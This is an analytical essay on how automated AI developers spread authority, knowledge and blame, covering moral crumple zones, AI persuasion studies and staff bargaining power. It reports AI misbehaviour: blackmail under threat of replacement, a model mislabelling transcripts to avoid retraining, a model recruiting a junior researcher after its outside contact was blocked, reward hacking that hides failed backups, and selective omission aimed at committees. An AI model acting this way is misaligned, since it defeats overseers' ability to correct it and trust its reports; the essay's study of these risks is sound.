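A manager may have the right to make a decision, the power to change its outcome, knowledge of the decision, and liability if it turns out badly. Liability here includes losing a job or reputation as well as losing in court. In a small research group, one person often has all four. For example, a researcher who changes a training program and runs it has the right to make the change, can undo it, knows how it works, and will have to explain any failure.

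Authority, power, knowledge and liability can each exist without the others. The British monarch has the right to refuse a law that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and the monarch doesn't have to read the law and can't be sued over it. A datacentre technician can cut the electricity to a training run without having permission to do so or knowing what the run is for. A researcher who left the company last year may know exactly why a new safety test won't work, but no longer has a vote or access to the company's systems. An insurer may be liable for a failure that it did not foresee and could not have prevented.

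Automation tends to separate knowledge and power from the right to decide. When something goes wrong, the person with that right is often still held liable, or else whoever was closest to the failure.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

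One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a blockage in the cooling system, the reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They therefore thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

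The operators made the accident much worse. They had the authority to turn off the pumps but didn't know enough to use it well. The plant's managers, though, had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and other people had designed the control room. Newspapers mostly blamed "human error", by which they meant the operators.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had mostly monitored automated aircraft suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew about the icing problem and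 had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still focused on the pilots' confusion.

Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish argues that this makes the pilot the only part of the system that can officially fail when a handover goes wrong. An AI company could create the same effect by treating its agents' work as safe once a person has approved it.

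Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a sudden, well-publicised accident.

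### The driver in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Within days, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber's own system would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and began to steer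 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. By law, the NTSB does not assign blame in its findings. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and brought no criminal charge against Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

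Elish's concept fits this case only partly. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had real power over the outcome and could have seen the danger by looking up. She deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent. Uber had decided how much would depend on her attention, but she was the only one who got a criminal record.

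### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

A human reviewer can do harm if their presence persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have refused. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that this often happens in government. It examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

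A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an agency can have someone approve whatever the machine recommends. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule risk scores to detain defendants whose scores supported release. None of the seven documents that require meaningful human involvement defines what that means.

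Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew that such programs could be inaccurate and biased, but allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has the influence that worried the court. Relying on the judge's discretion made the program seem acceptable but did not make it more accurate.

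Human oversight can also move blame downwards. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false match by facial recognition software, which the police chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies that supplied the software had put it into use, but he blamed the investigators and disciplined two of them.

Green's examples mostly involve simple scoring tools and front-line officials, and some overseers do better. Staff who used a child-welfare program in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. Still, an AI company could easily claim the benefits of both automation and human oversight, as Green says governments do. It could tell investors that its agents do better research than its staff and tell regulators that its staff check the agents. Both claims can be true, because checking work is sometimes easier than doing it, but the company should have to show which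 kinds of work its staff can check.

### Reasons and traceability

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control in a 2018 paper that discusses autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. The definition has two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If soldiers have a reason to spare a building with civilians inside, a weapon under their control must act differently once civilians enter. Having a soldier press the button isn't enough if the weapon can't respond to that reason. A system can also meet the condition without anyone approving each action. The Uber car failed the condition because it detected an object in its path but did not respond to the fact that a person was crossing.

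Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A misaligned AI fails tracking almost by definition, however many people approve its work. An aligned AI whose research nobody understands could pass tracking and fail tracing, as Safer-4 seems to in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But the company needs people who understand the system to check whether it responds to the right reasons, so staff who have lost tracing may be unable to tell whether they still have tracking.

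The definition also leaves open whose reasons are relevant. An AI that skipped safety tests because the chief executive was in a hurry would be responding to a human reason, but not to the public's reasons for wanting the tests.

### A signature on a training change

Suppose agents at a heavily automated developer propose a new program for grading a model's work during training. It would shorten the next training run by a week. One group of agents designed it, another tested it on 9,000 practice tasks, and a third reviewed the results and recommended approval. Company policy requires a research lead to sign off. The lead has 24 such decisions to make in an eight-hour day, which leaves twenty minutes for this one. The lead reads a two-page summary, asks a sensible question, gets a good answer and signs.

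The new program gives full marks whenever the record of a task is missing. During training, the model learns to lose the record when a task goes badly. Three months after release, customers discover that it has been hiding failed backups, and several have lost data.

The lead could in principle have found the flaw, but was unlikely to. It had affected 37 of the 9,000 practice tasks, and the summary accurately listed 99.6% of records as complete. If the lead had spent five hours reading 30 tasks at random, the chance of seeing one of the 37 would have been only about 12%. A 95% chance would have required reading about 700 tasks, which would have taken nearly three weeks of full-time work. The engineer who wrote the old grading program would have thought to ask about missing records, but had moved to another team and never saw the summary.

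The lead could also have stopped the change by refusing to sign. But the agents would probably have come back within the hour with an answer or a new version, and the lead would have been no better able to judge it. The executives had more power. They had decided that one person should make 24 of these decisions a day, and they could have required the old program's author to review its replacement.

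| | Right to decide | Power to change the outcome | Knowledge of the flaw | Likely consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Yes | Mostly to delay | A summary that obscured it | Blame inside the company |
| Author of the old program | No | Little | Would have known where to look | None |
| Executives | Yes | Set the workload and the rules | None | Lawsuits against the company |
| AI agents | No | Wrote the change and the summary | Had all the records | Perhaps retraining |

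The lead is the only human named on the approval. Bodkin and colleagues would hold accountable whoever directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI had done. This resembles the American aviation rule that makes the pilot the "final authority" over an aircraft, but Bodkin and colleagues would also test whether the person understands the work. Under the policy in the example, the lead is accountable without such a test.

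Small changes to the story would make the blame more or less fair. If the summary had warned about the missing records and the lead had skipped that page, the lead would resemble Vasquez. If the lead had asked for a week to investigate and the executives had refused, the lead would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. If the lead had personally set the twenty-minute limit, the lead would be more like Detroit's police chief.

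### Operators who built the machine

AI researchers differ from Elish's operators in ways that weaken the comparison. Senior researchers helped build the agents whose work they approve, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island didn't design their control room and the pilots of Flight 447 didn't write the autopilot's software. Senior researchers also chose to work this way and are very well paid, so they share responsibility for automating the research.

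These facts make the lead more responsible for the arrangement, but they do not give the lead any more knowledge of the particular flaw. Even a well-paid lead cannot read 700 records in twenty minutes. A single lead also has limited power over the arrangement, because the company can give the same approval queue to someone else if the lead resigns in protest. The concept therefore best fits newer employees who inherit the queue, and it hardly fits the executives who created it.

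The lead might also escape public blame for the same reason the Therac-25 technicians did. A flaw in a model's training can take months to appear, and by then outsiders may be more interested in the company than in a single approval.

In the main legal case so far, California likewise blames the company and does not single out any engineer or reviewer. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", a placeholder that lets the state add defendants later. It blames the break-in on OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment and on a culture that it says puts growth before safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation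 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, about a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT users, does name an individual, but he is the chief executive, Sam Altman.

California's allegations against OpenAI remain unproven. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents in testing, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in penalties. A court could count many more violations, but the orders and the surrender of profits may matter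 more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

The suit is weak evidence about how an AI company would treat its own reviewers. California is suing under laws on business practices and public nuisance, so the business is the natural defendant. A company can still dismiss someone whom no court would punish. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI fired three safety employees who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and that they dispute its reasons. The firings don't show that OpenAI blamed them for the break-in, but they do show that employees can lose their jobs long before a court decides what the company did wrong.

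### How a signature can reassure outsiders

In the grading example, the company could truthfully tell its board, its insurers and a regulator that a senior researcher approves every training change. Each might then look less closely. The board might not ask for an independent test, and the regulator might inspect another company whose paperwork looked worse. If the company admitted that nobody could check these changes properly, all three would probably ask many more questions.

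California accuses OpenAI of giving false reassurance of this kind. It alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but did not learn that it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face reported the attack.

Removing the signature wouldn't necessarily help, because without a named approver, everyone involved may be able to blame someone else. Outsiders could instead ask how long each approval took, what the approver read, and what happened the last time someone refused. They would learn little from the number of refusals alone, because a reviewer who never refuses may be careless or may be working with very good agents.

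Blaming the approver can also end an investigation too early. If the company dismisses the research lead and declares the problem solved, it may never ask why the agents' summary left out the missing records, or whether the omission was deliberate. The next lead would have the same twenty minutes to read each summary from the same agents.

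## A small staff as a target for influence

The research lead who approved the faulty grading program relied on a summary that obscured the flaw. The agents that wrote the summary may have made an honest mistake, but a misaligned system could deliberately mislead people in the same way, and could concentrate on the few whose decisions matter most.

The argument that an AI system could sway a whole company by swaying a handful of people has three premises. The first is that a few people make the decisions that matter. The second is that AI systems talk to those people all day and know their messages and habits. The third is that the same systems produce most of the evidence those people see.

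### How well the premises hold

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) supports the first premise by noting that only a few organisations, each led by a small number of people, develop the most advanced AI. The paper focuses on the risk that those leaders might use AI to seize power, but the same concentration would help an AI trying to influence them. However, boards, courts and governments can overturn a company's decision, and staff can refuse to carry it out. The premise therefore holds best for decisions made quickly and in secret, such as whether to keep running a suspicious model inside the company.

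A developer can partly choose how much its AI agents know about its staff. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, but an agent can read an executive's email only if someone gives it access. It is unclear how much personal knowledge would help an agent influence someone. Political scientists have found that tailoring messages to individual voters has modest effects.

The third premise is the strongest. If 300 people are responsible for 300,000 agents, they have to rely on AI summaries for nearly everything they know about the work.

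Even if all three premises are true, a system still has to be able to change what these people decide, and to do it before anyone else notices.

### Kinds of influence

An AI system can influence someone through honest argument, by giving true and relevant reasons. A company wants its AI systems to do this, and a misaligned system could do it too whenever the truth suited its goals. Selective reporting can also consist entirely of true statements, but it leaves out facts that would have changed the person's mind.

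Staff who become fond of a model through flattery or attachment may excuse its faults or resist its replacement. Favours and career benefits can have the same result without any fondness. For example, a manager may be promoted because their agents produce the company's best results, and then has a reason to keep those agents running. The agents don't need to offer a bargain for this to happen, and to an outsider it looks the same as good work.

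Threats are riskier for the system because a victim who reports one gives the company clear evidence of misalignment. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 relies on ordinary office politics and might blackmail an official only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught.

### Persuasion in conversation

AI models can now persuade people more effectively than very skilled humans can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points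 further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The models' advantage seems to come from how many claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is worrying for staff who read AI reports all day, since nothing slows those reports to human speed.

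The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But the effect wouldn't have to last for a system trying to win one person's vote on a particular day.

Persuasion may affect actions, such as votes and signatures, differently from opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A company that surveyed its staff's opinions of an AI system could therefore miss the system's influence on what they approve.

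Hidden persuasion in everyday use has been much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

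The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Staff at an AI company would not have this protection, because the next training run and the safety of the current model come up every day. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the result, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than others.

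Another test by Velez and colleagues is more like work at an AI company. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to take a positive view with some participants and a balanced view with the rest. The positive slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of stealth, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. Participants knew the topic and only the slant was hidden, as it would be if a researcher asked a misaligned agent whether an experiment looked safe.

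None of these experiments tried to change an expert's firm belief about their own work. Knowing more about an issue seems to protect people a little. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

### Why control of information may matter more

Persuasion has to overcome the evidence a person already has, but a system that controls that evidence can steer even someone who reasons perfectly to a particular decision.

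Suppose a committee member thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and will vote to stop it if that rises above 50%. Two independent tests then produce warnings, each three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If the member learns of both warnings, their estimate should rise to 69% and they should vote to stop. If a very persuasive conversation then lowered the estimate by 13 points, roughly the effect of AI in the policy experiments, it would still be 56%. But if the model's report leaves out both tests, the estimate stays at 20% and the member votes to continue. A careful member may be harder to persuade, but being careful doesn't help them weigh tests they don't know about. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured agreement, not probability, but it shows why omission can have more effect than argument.

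Some models already distort records to avoid the consequences of accurate ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that the developer would use this label to train such refusals away, Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead said that the opposite label would discourage such refusals in future models, the error rate fell to 16.7%. Anyone who relied on the label totals would have been misled, even without reading any persuasive text.

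A stricter definition of the label reduced the figure from 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often declined to answer, which at least alerts people to a problem. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Anthropic's models were especially likely to defend.

Minor control over how information is presented may have little effect. The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that listing sponsored products first didn't significantly change what people chose. But the shoppers could still see the other products, whereas a committee can't see a test that a report omits.

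### Employees and users who take a model's side

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, was sentient. He had been testing whether it produced biased or hateful language. He took his case to managers, who reviewed the evidence and rejected his claim. He then sought a lawyer for LaMDA and published some of his conversations with the chatbot. Google put him on leave for breaching its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

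LaMDA was far weaker than the models of 2026, and nobody has shown that it was trying to recruit Lemoine. An employee can also have honest reasons to take a model's interests seriously, so siding with a model doesn't prove manipulation. But the case shows that technical knowledge and a job looking for a model's faults don't reliably prevent attachment. It also shows that one persuaded employee may achieve little in a large company, since Lemoine had no power over LaMDA's future and the colleagues who had that power disagreed with him. If he had sat on a committee of ten that made the decision, he might have had the deciding vote.

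In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Many users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. The paper also reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive could lead users to oppose its retirement.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other people objected for practical reasons, having spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it before OpenAI removed it without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 6,262 posts about collective action, about 11% of those it could classify. These posts came from people who cared enough to protest, so they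 don't show how common attachment is among all users.

Practical dependence on AI agents may be a larger danger inside an AI company than emotional attachment to them. A research manager who would lose 1,000 agents halfway through a project has a strong reason to argue against shutting them down, even if the manager feels nothing for them.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

In 2025 the researchers behind Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In one version, the researchers also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each version 100 times per model, and some of the blackmail rates were very high:

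| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |

No model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict. The researchers had also deliberately closed off gentler options. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the model could not reach the chief executive or the rest of the board. The results therefore show what models did when they had few other options, but provide little evidence of how often that would happen. They are also unusually relevant to concerns about a small human staff, because only one person within the model's reach could stop the replacement. If the model could have reached a second such person, it would have had an honest alternative.

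According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this evaluation. Some of that improvement may come from the models recognising the test. The blogger Willison quotes Haiku 4.5's system card, the safety document published with the model, in which Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it was in a test. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signs of such awareness in Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period, raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below 96%, but it means a score of zero doesn't prove that a model would avoid blackmail outside a test.

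In February 2026 an AI agent publicly pressured Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting program, by publishing a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's anonymous operator later described it as a social experiment, which makes it hard to know how much of the attack originated with the agent.

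A model can also use an employee to get around its own limits without threatening anyone. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 assisted a safety team and concluded that the company was misreporting a safety result. Leaders told it to drop the matter, and the company's systems blocked its attempts to contact outsiders. Claude then gave a hesitant junior researcher evidence and helped her word a question, which she posted in a channel shared with safety researchers at other companies. It also told her repeatedly that she didn't have to act.

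The model's concern was legitimate in the story, and most of what it told her was true, but it had found a person to do what the company had stopped it from doing. Another AI played the researcher, so the simulation doesn't show that a real employee would have agreed. Lynch and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, and they have no reliable measure of how often models behave this way.

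### One vote in ten, or 300 in 3,000

Suppose a committee of ten needs six votes to stop using an AI system, and exactly six members want to stop. If the system changes one of those six minds, the vote is 5–5 and the system keeps running. If a department of 3,000 people voted on the same question, with the same 60% in favour of stopping, the system would have to change 300 of 1,800 minds to produce a tie.

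The table assumes that the system approaches everyone who wants to stop it, and that each decides independently:

| | Committee of ten | Department of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People to approach | 6 | 1,800 |
| Minds it must change | 1 | 300 |
| Chance of success if it sways each person 5% of the time | 26% | Almost none |
| If it sways each person 10% of the time | 47% | Almost none |
| If it sways each person 20% of the time | 74% | Almost certain |
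| Chance that someone reports it, if 1 person in 1,000 would | 0.6% | 83% |

A weakly persuasive system has a fair chance of winning over the committee but almost none of winning over the larger department. The department's size stops protecting it once the system can sway more than about one person in six. If the system can sway 20% of people, it wins over the department almost every time but fails with the committee about a quarter of the time.

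The larger group is also much more likely to expose the attempt, even if hardly anyone in it is alert. Members can improve the group's chances further by comparing notes, because two people who noticed nothing alone may discover that the system gave them different accounts. Six people make 15 possible pairs, while 1,800 make about 1.6 million, though most of those pairs will never talk.

Assuming that people form their judgments independently makes both the department and the committee look harder to influence than they are, because one forged test result could change every mind in either group at once. The department's advantage would then be that someone in it is more likely to have seen the original data.

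Companies leave safety decisions to a small group, even when they employ 3,000 people. If a committee of ten decides, the other employees can help only by telling it what they know or by refusing to carry out its decision. A large staff therefore gives little protection if secrecy keeps it from learning what the committee is deciding.

### How long the defences would last

Hidden persuasion has had modest results, which is reassuring about the chatbots of 2026, but later systems will probably be better at it. Early AI systems were no more persuasive than ordinary people, and newer ones beat champion debaters. People's reading speed somewhat limits how far a system can persuade them through the volume of text, but it doesn't limit how well the system chooses what to leave out.

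Staff at AI companies know that models can mislead them, but a warning may protect them less than they expect. In the shopping experiment, some people saw a "Sponsored" label and were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products. They still chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, only slightly less often than people without the warning. When the model hid its intentions, the figure was 40.7%, so an AI that has to stay covert is less persuasive. Lemoine's job was to find faults in LaMDA, so he had more warning than the shoppers did. As models improve, staff will also have more good reasons to follow their advice, which makes it hard to stay suspicious of everything the models write.

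If many copies of one AI joined in a campaign to influence the staff, they might leave traces. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can look for it. An AI company can go further than an outside auditor because it can keep every conversation. It could put the same question to copies that advise different executives and look for answers that change to suit the listener. This would work well against clumsy flattery or inconsistent stories, but badly if every copy left out the same fact, because their answers would agree. A campaign aimed at six people also leaves much less text to find than one aimed at 1,800. If the company needs AI to search its records, it has to trust that AI too, and the labelling experiment suggests that models may not report behaviour they approve of.

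A small group is easier to protect, and this defence could outlast the others. A company could give ten decision-makers AI advisers built on different developers' models and have people review every conversation, which would be much harder to do for 3,000 employees. It could also keep one or two members away from AI advice altogether, so that improvements in the model would not increase its influence over them. But those members would still need evidence that was not selected by the model, so someone on the staff would have to be able to run a test and read the results without its help.

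## What a large workforce can refuse to do

A committee of ten can vote for something dangerous, but if the company depends on human labour, other people have to carry out the decision. They can refuse, strike or leave, and they can tell the board, a regulator or a newspaper what is happening. A heavily automated company could carry out the same decision without their help.

Refusing and leaving give employees bargaining power only while the company needs them. An engineer who knows nothing of the chief executive's plans can still delay them by walking out, if nobody else can do the job. Being a witness requires only that a person is present and understands what they see, so even an easily replaced note-taker, who couldn't delay the plans, may know enough to expose them.

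Employees have influenced events at OpenAI both by talking about quitting and by passing information to the board. In the company's early years, its executives discussed playing governments off against one another for funding, an idea known internally as the "countries plan". According to a *New Yorker* investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, they dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he was never serious about it. The investigation also reports that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Sam Altman, the chief executive, briefed the board for many hours without mentioning this. Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of it from an employee who took her aside as she left the meeting.

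### The letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. By that night 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, and three of the four directors who had approved his firing left the board.

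The threat was credible because the staff could go to Microsoft. The company had already hired Altman and Brockman, and PYMNTS reports that it told the signers it would offer all of them jobs. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to keep the team from scattering to rivals.

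If the board had refused, it would have been left with 23 employees. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, also signed the letter. He testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The staff did not win alone, since investors also pressed for Altman's return, but the investors had more to fear because the staff were ready to leave.

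### The same letter when AI does 90% of the work

Suppose OpenAI had still employed 770 people, but AI agents did 90% of the work and the rest needed only 77 people. If all the signers left, the 23 others could do about 30% of the remaining work, compared with about 3% of the company's work without the agents. The table assumes that everyone is equally productive and can do any human job.

| | November 2023 | AI does 90% |
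|---|---|---|
| People the work requires | 770 | 77 |
| People who stay | 23 | 23 |
| Work that continues if agents can carry on alone | 3% | 93% |
| Work that continues if every project needs its human part | 3% | 30% |
| People the company must hire to recover fully | 747 | 54 |

The two middle rows are far apart, so the effect of a walkout can't be judged from the 90% figure without knowing what the other 10% is. If people do the final tenth of every project, a walkout still stops most of the company's work. If they instead work on separate projects, hardly anyone outside the company would notice for weeks. *AI 2027* describes a case between these two, in which losing every human in June 2027 would halve OpenBrain's speed.

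Surplus staff also weaken the threat to quit. If the company had kept only the 77 people it needed and 97% of them had signed, two would have stayed, and the board would have been nearly as desperate as it was in 2023. Bargaining power therefore depends on how hard the staff are to replace, and a company could keep thousands of employees with almost no bargaining power.

An offer like Microsoft's would also be worth less. In 2023 the staff could have taken most of their skill and knowledge to another employer, but at an automated developer much of the skill would be in the models, which the company would keep. A rival with good agents of its own might want a few of the departing staff for what they knew, but would have little reason to hire all 747.

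The letter might still alarm customers, investors and the government, who would want to know why nearly everyone inside had signed it. But the signers would be acting mainly as witnesses, and outsiders would need some reason to believe them.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026 and still relied on them to set priorities and correct its agents, so a similar letter would probably have worked then. It would become much weaker once the company could run for several months without the people who signed.

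### When the staff overruled the witnesses

The November crisis complicates the view that employees are a check on reckless leaders, because the staff used their bargaining power to reverse a decision that the board had based largely on evidence from insiders. Before the board fired Altman, Sutskever had written to the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages and other material.

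Most of the employees who signed the letter had not seen the evidence, and they complained in it that the board had offered none for its allegations. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The firing also endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees may have sincerely thought Altman was the better leader, but they had money at stake and had heard mostly one side.

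If OpenAI had been more automated, the board might have been able to hold out, depending on whose instructions the agents followed after the firing. The directors could have ignored the letter if the agents had answered to them. But if Altman had kept control of the agents, even a unanimous board with a loyal staff might have struggled to remove him. Automation takes bargaining power from employees, but it doesn't necessarily give that power to whoever has the legal right to decide.

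### Resignations and disclosures since 2024

A company that needs its researchers has a reason to make them promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told the *New Yorker* that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team said its actual share was 1% to 2%. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, after both leaders had resigned. The staff lacked the bargaining power to make the company keep its promise, but a company with no need to retain them might not have made one.

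One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, got further. When he left OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms of these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the restriction. Kokotajlo had already left, so he could not pressure the company by withholding his labour. Disclosure worked because the practice was easy to explain and OpenAI would have been embarrassed to defend it.

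Disclosures about safety research have had less visible results. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI after it told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that the company's mission would be hard to achieve without such work. Her testimony became public, but it changed nothing at OpenAI because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

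The 2026 joint appeal by more than 1,200 AI workers suggests that many employees are still willing to speak up. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees that year, for reasons they dispute, shows how little a few people can do to protect themselves. Resigning has the further drawback of removing someone who might have noticed the next problem.

### An old obstacle to seizing power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups that the loss of employees' power could matter far beyond one company. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what leaders can do. A leader with an AI workforce loyal only to that leader would no longer need their cooperation. Strikes would lose much of their force, because AI systems could do the strikers' work.

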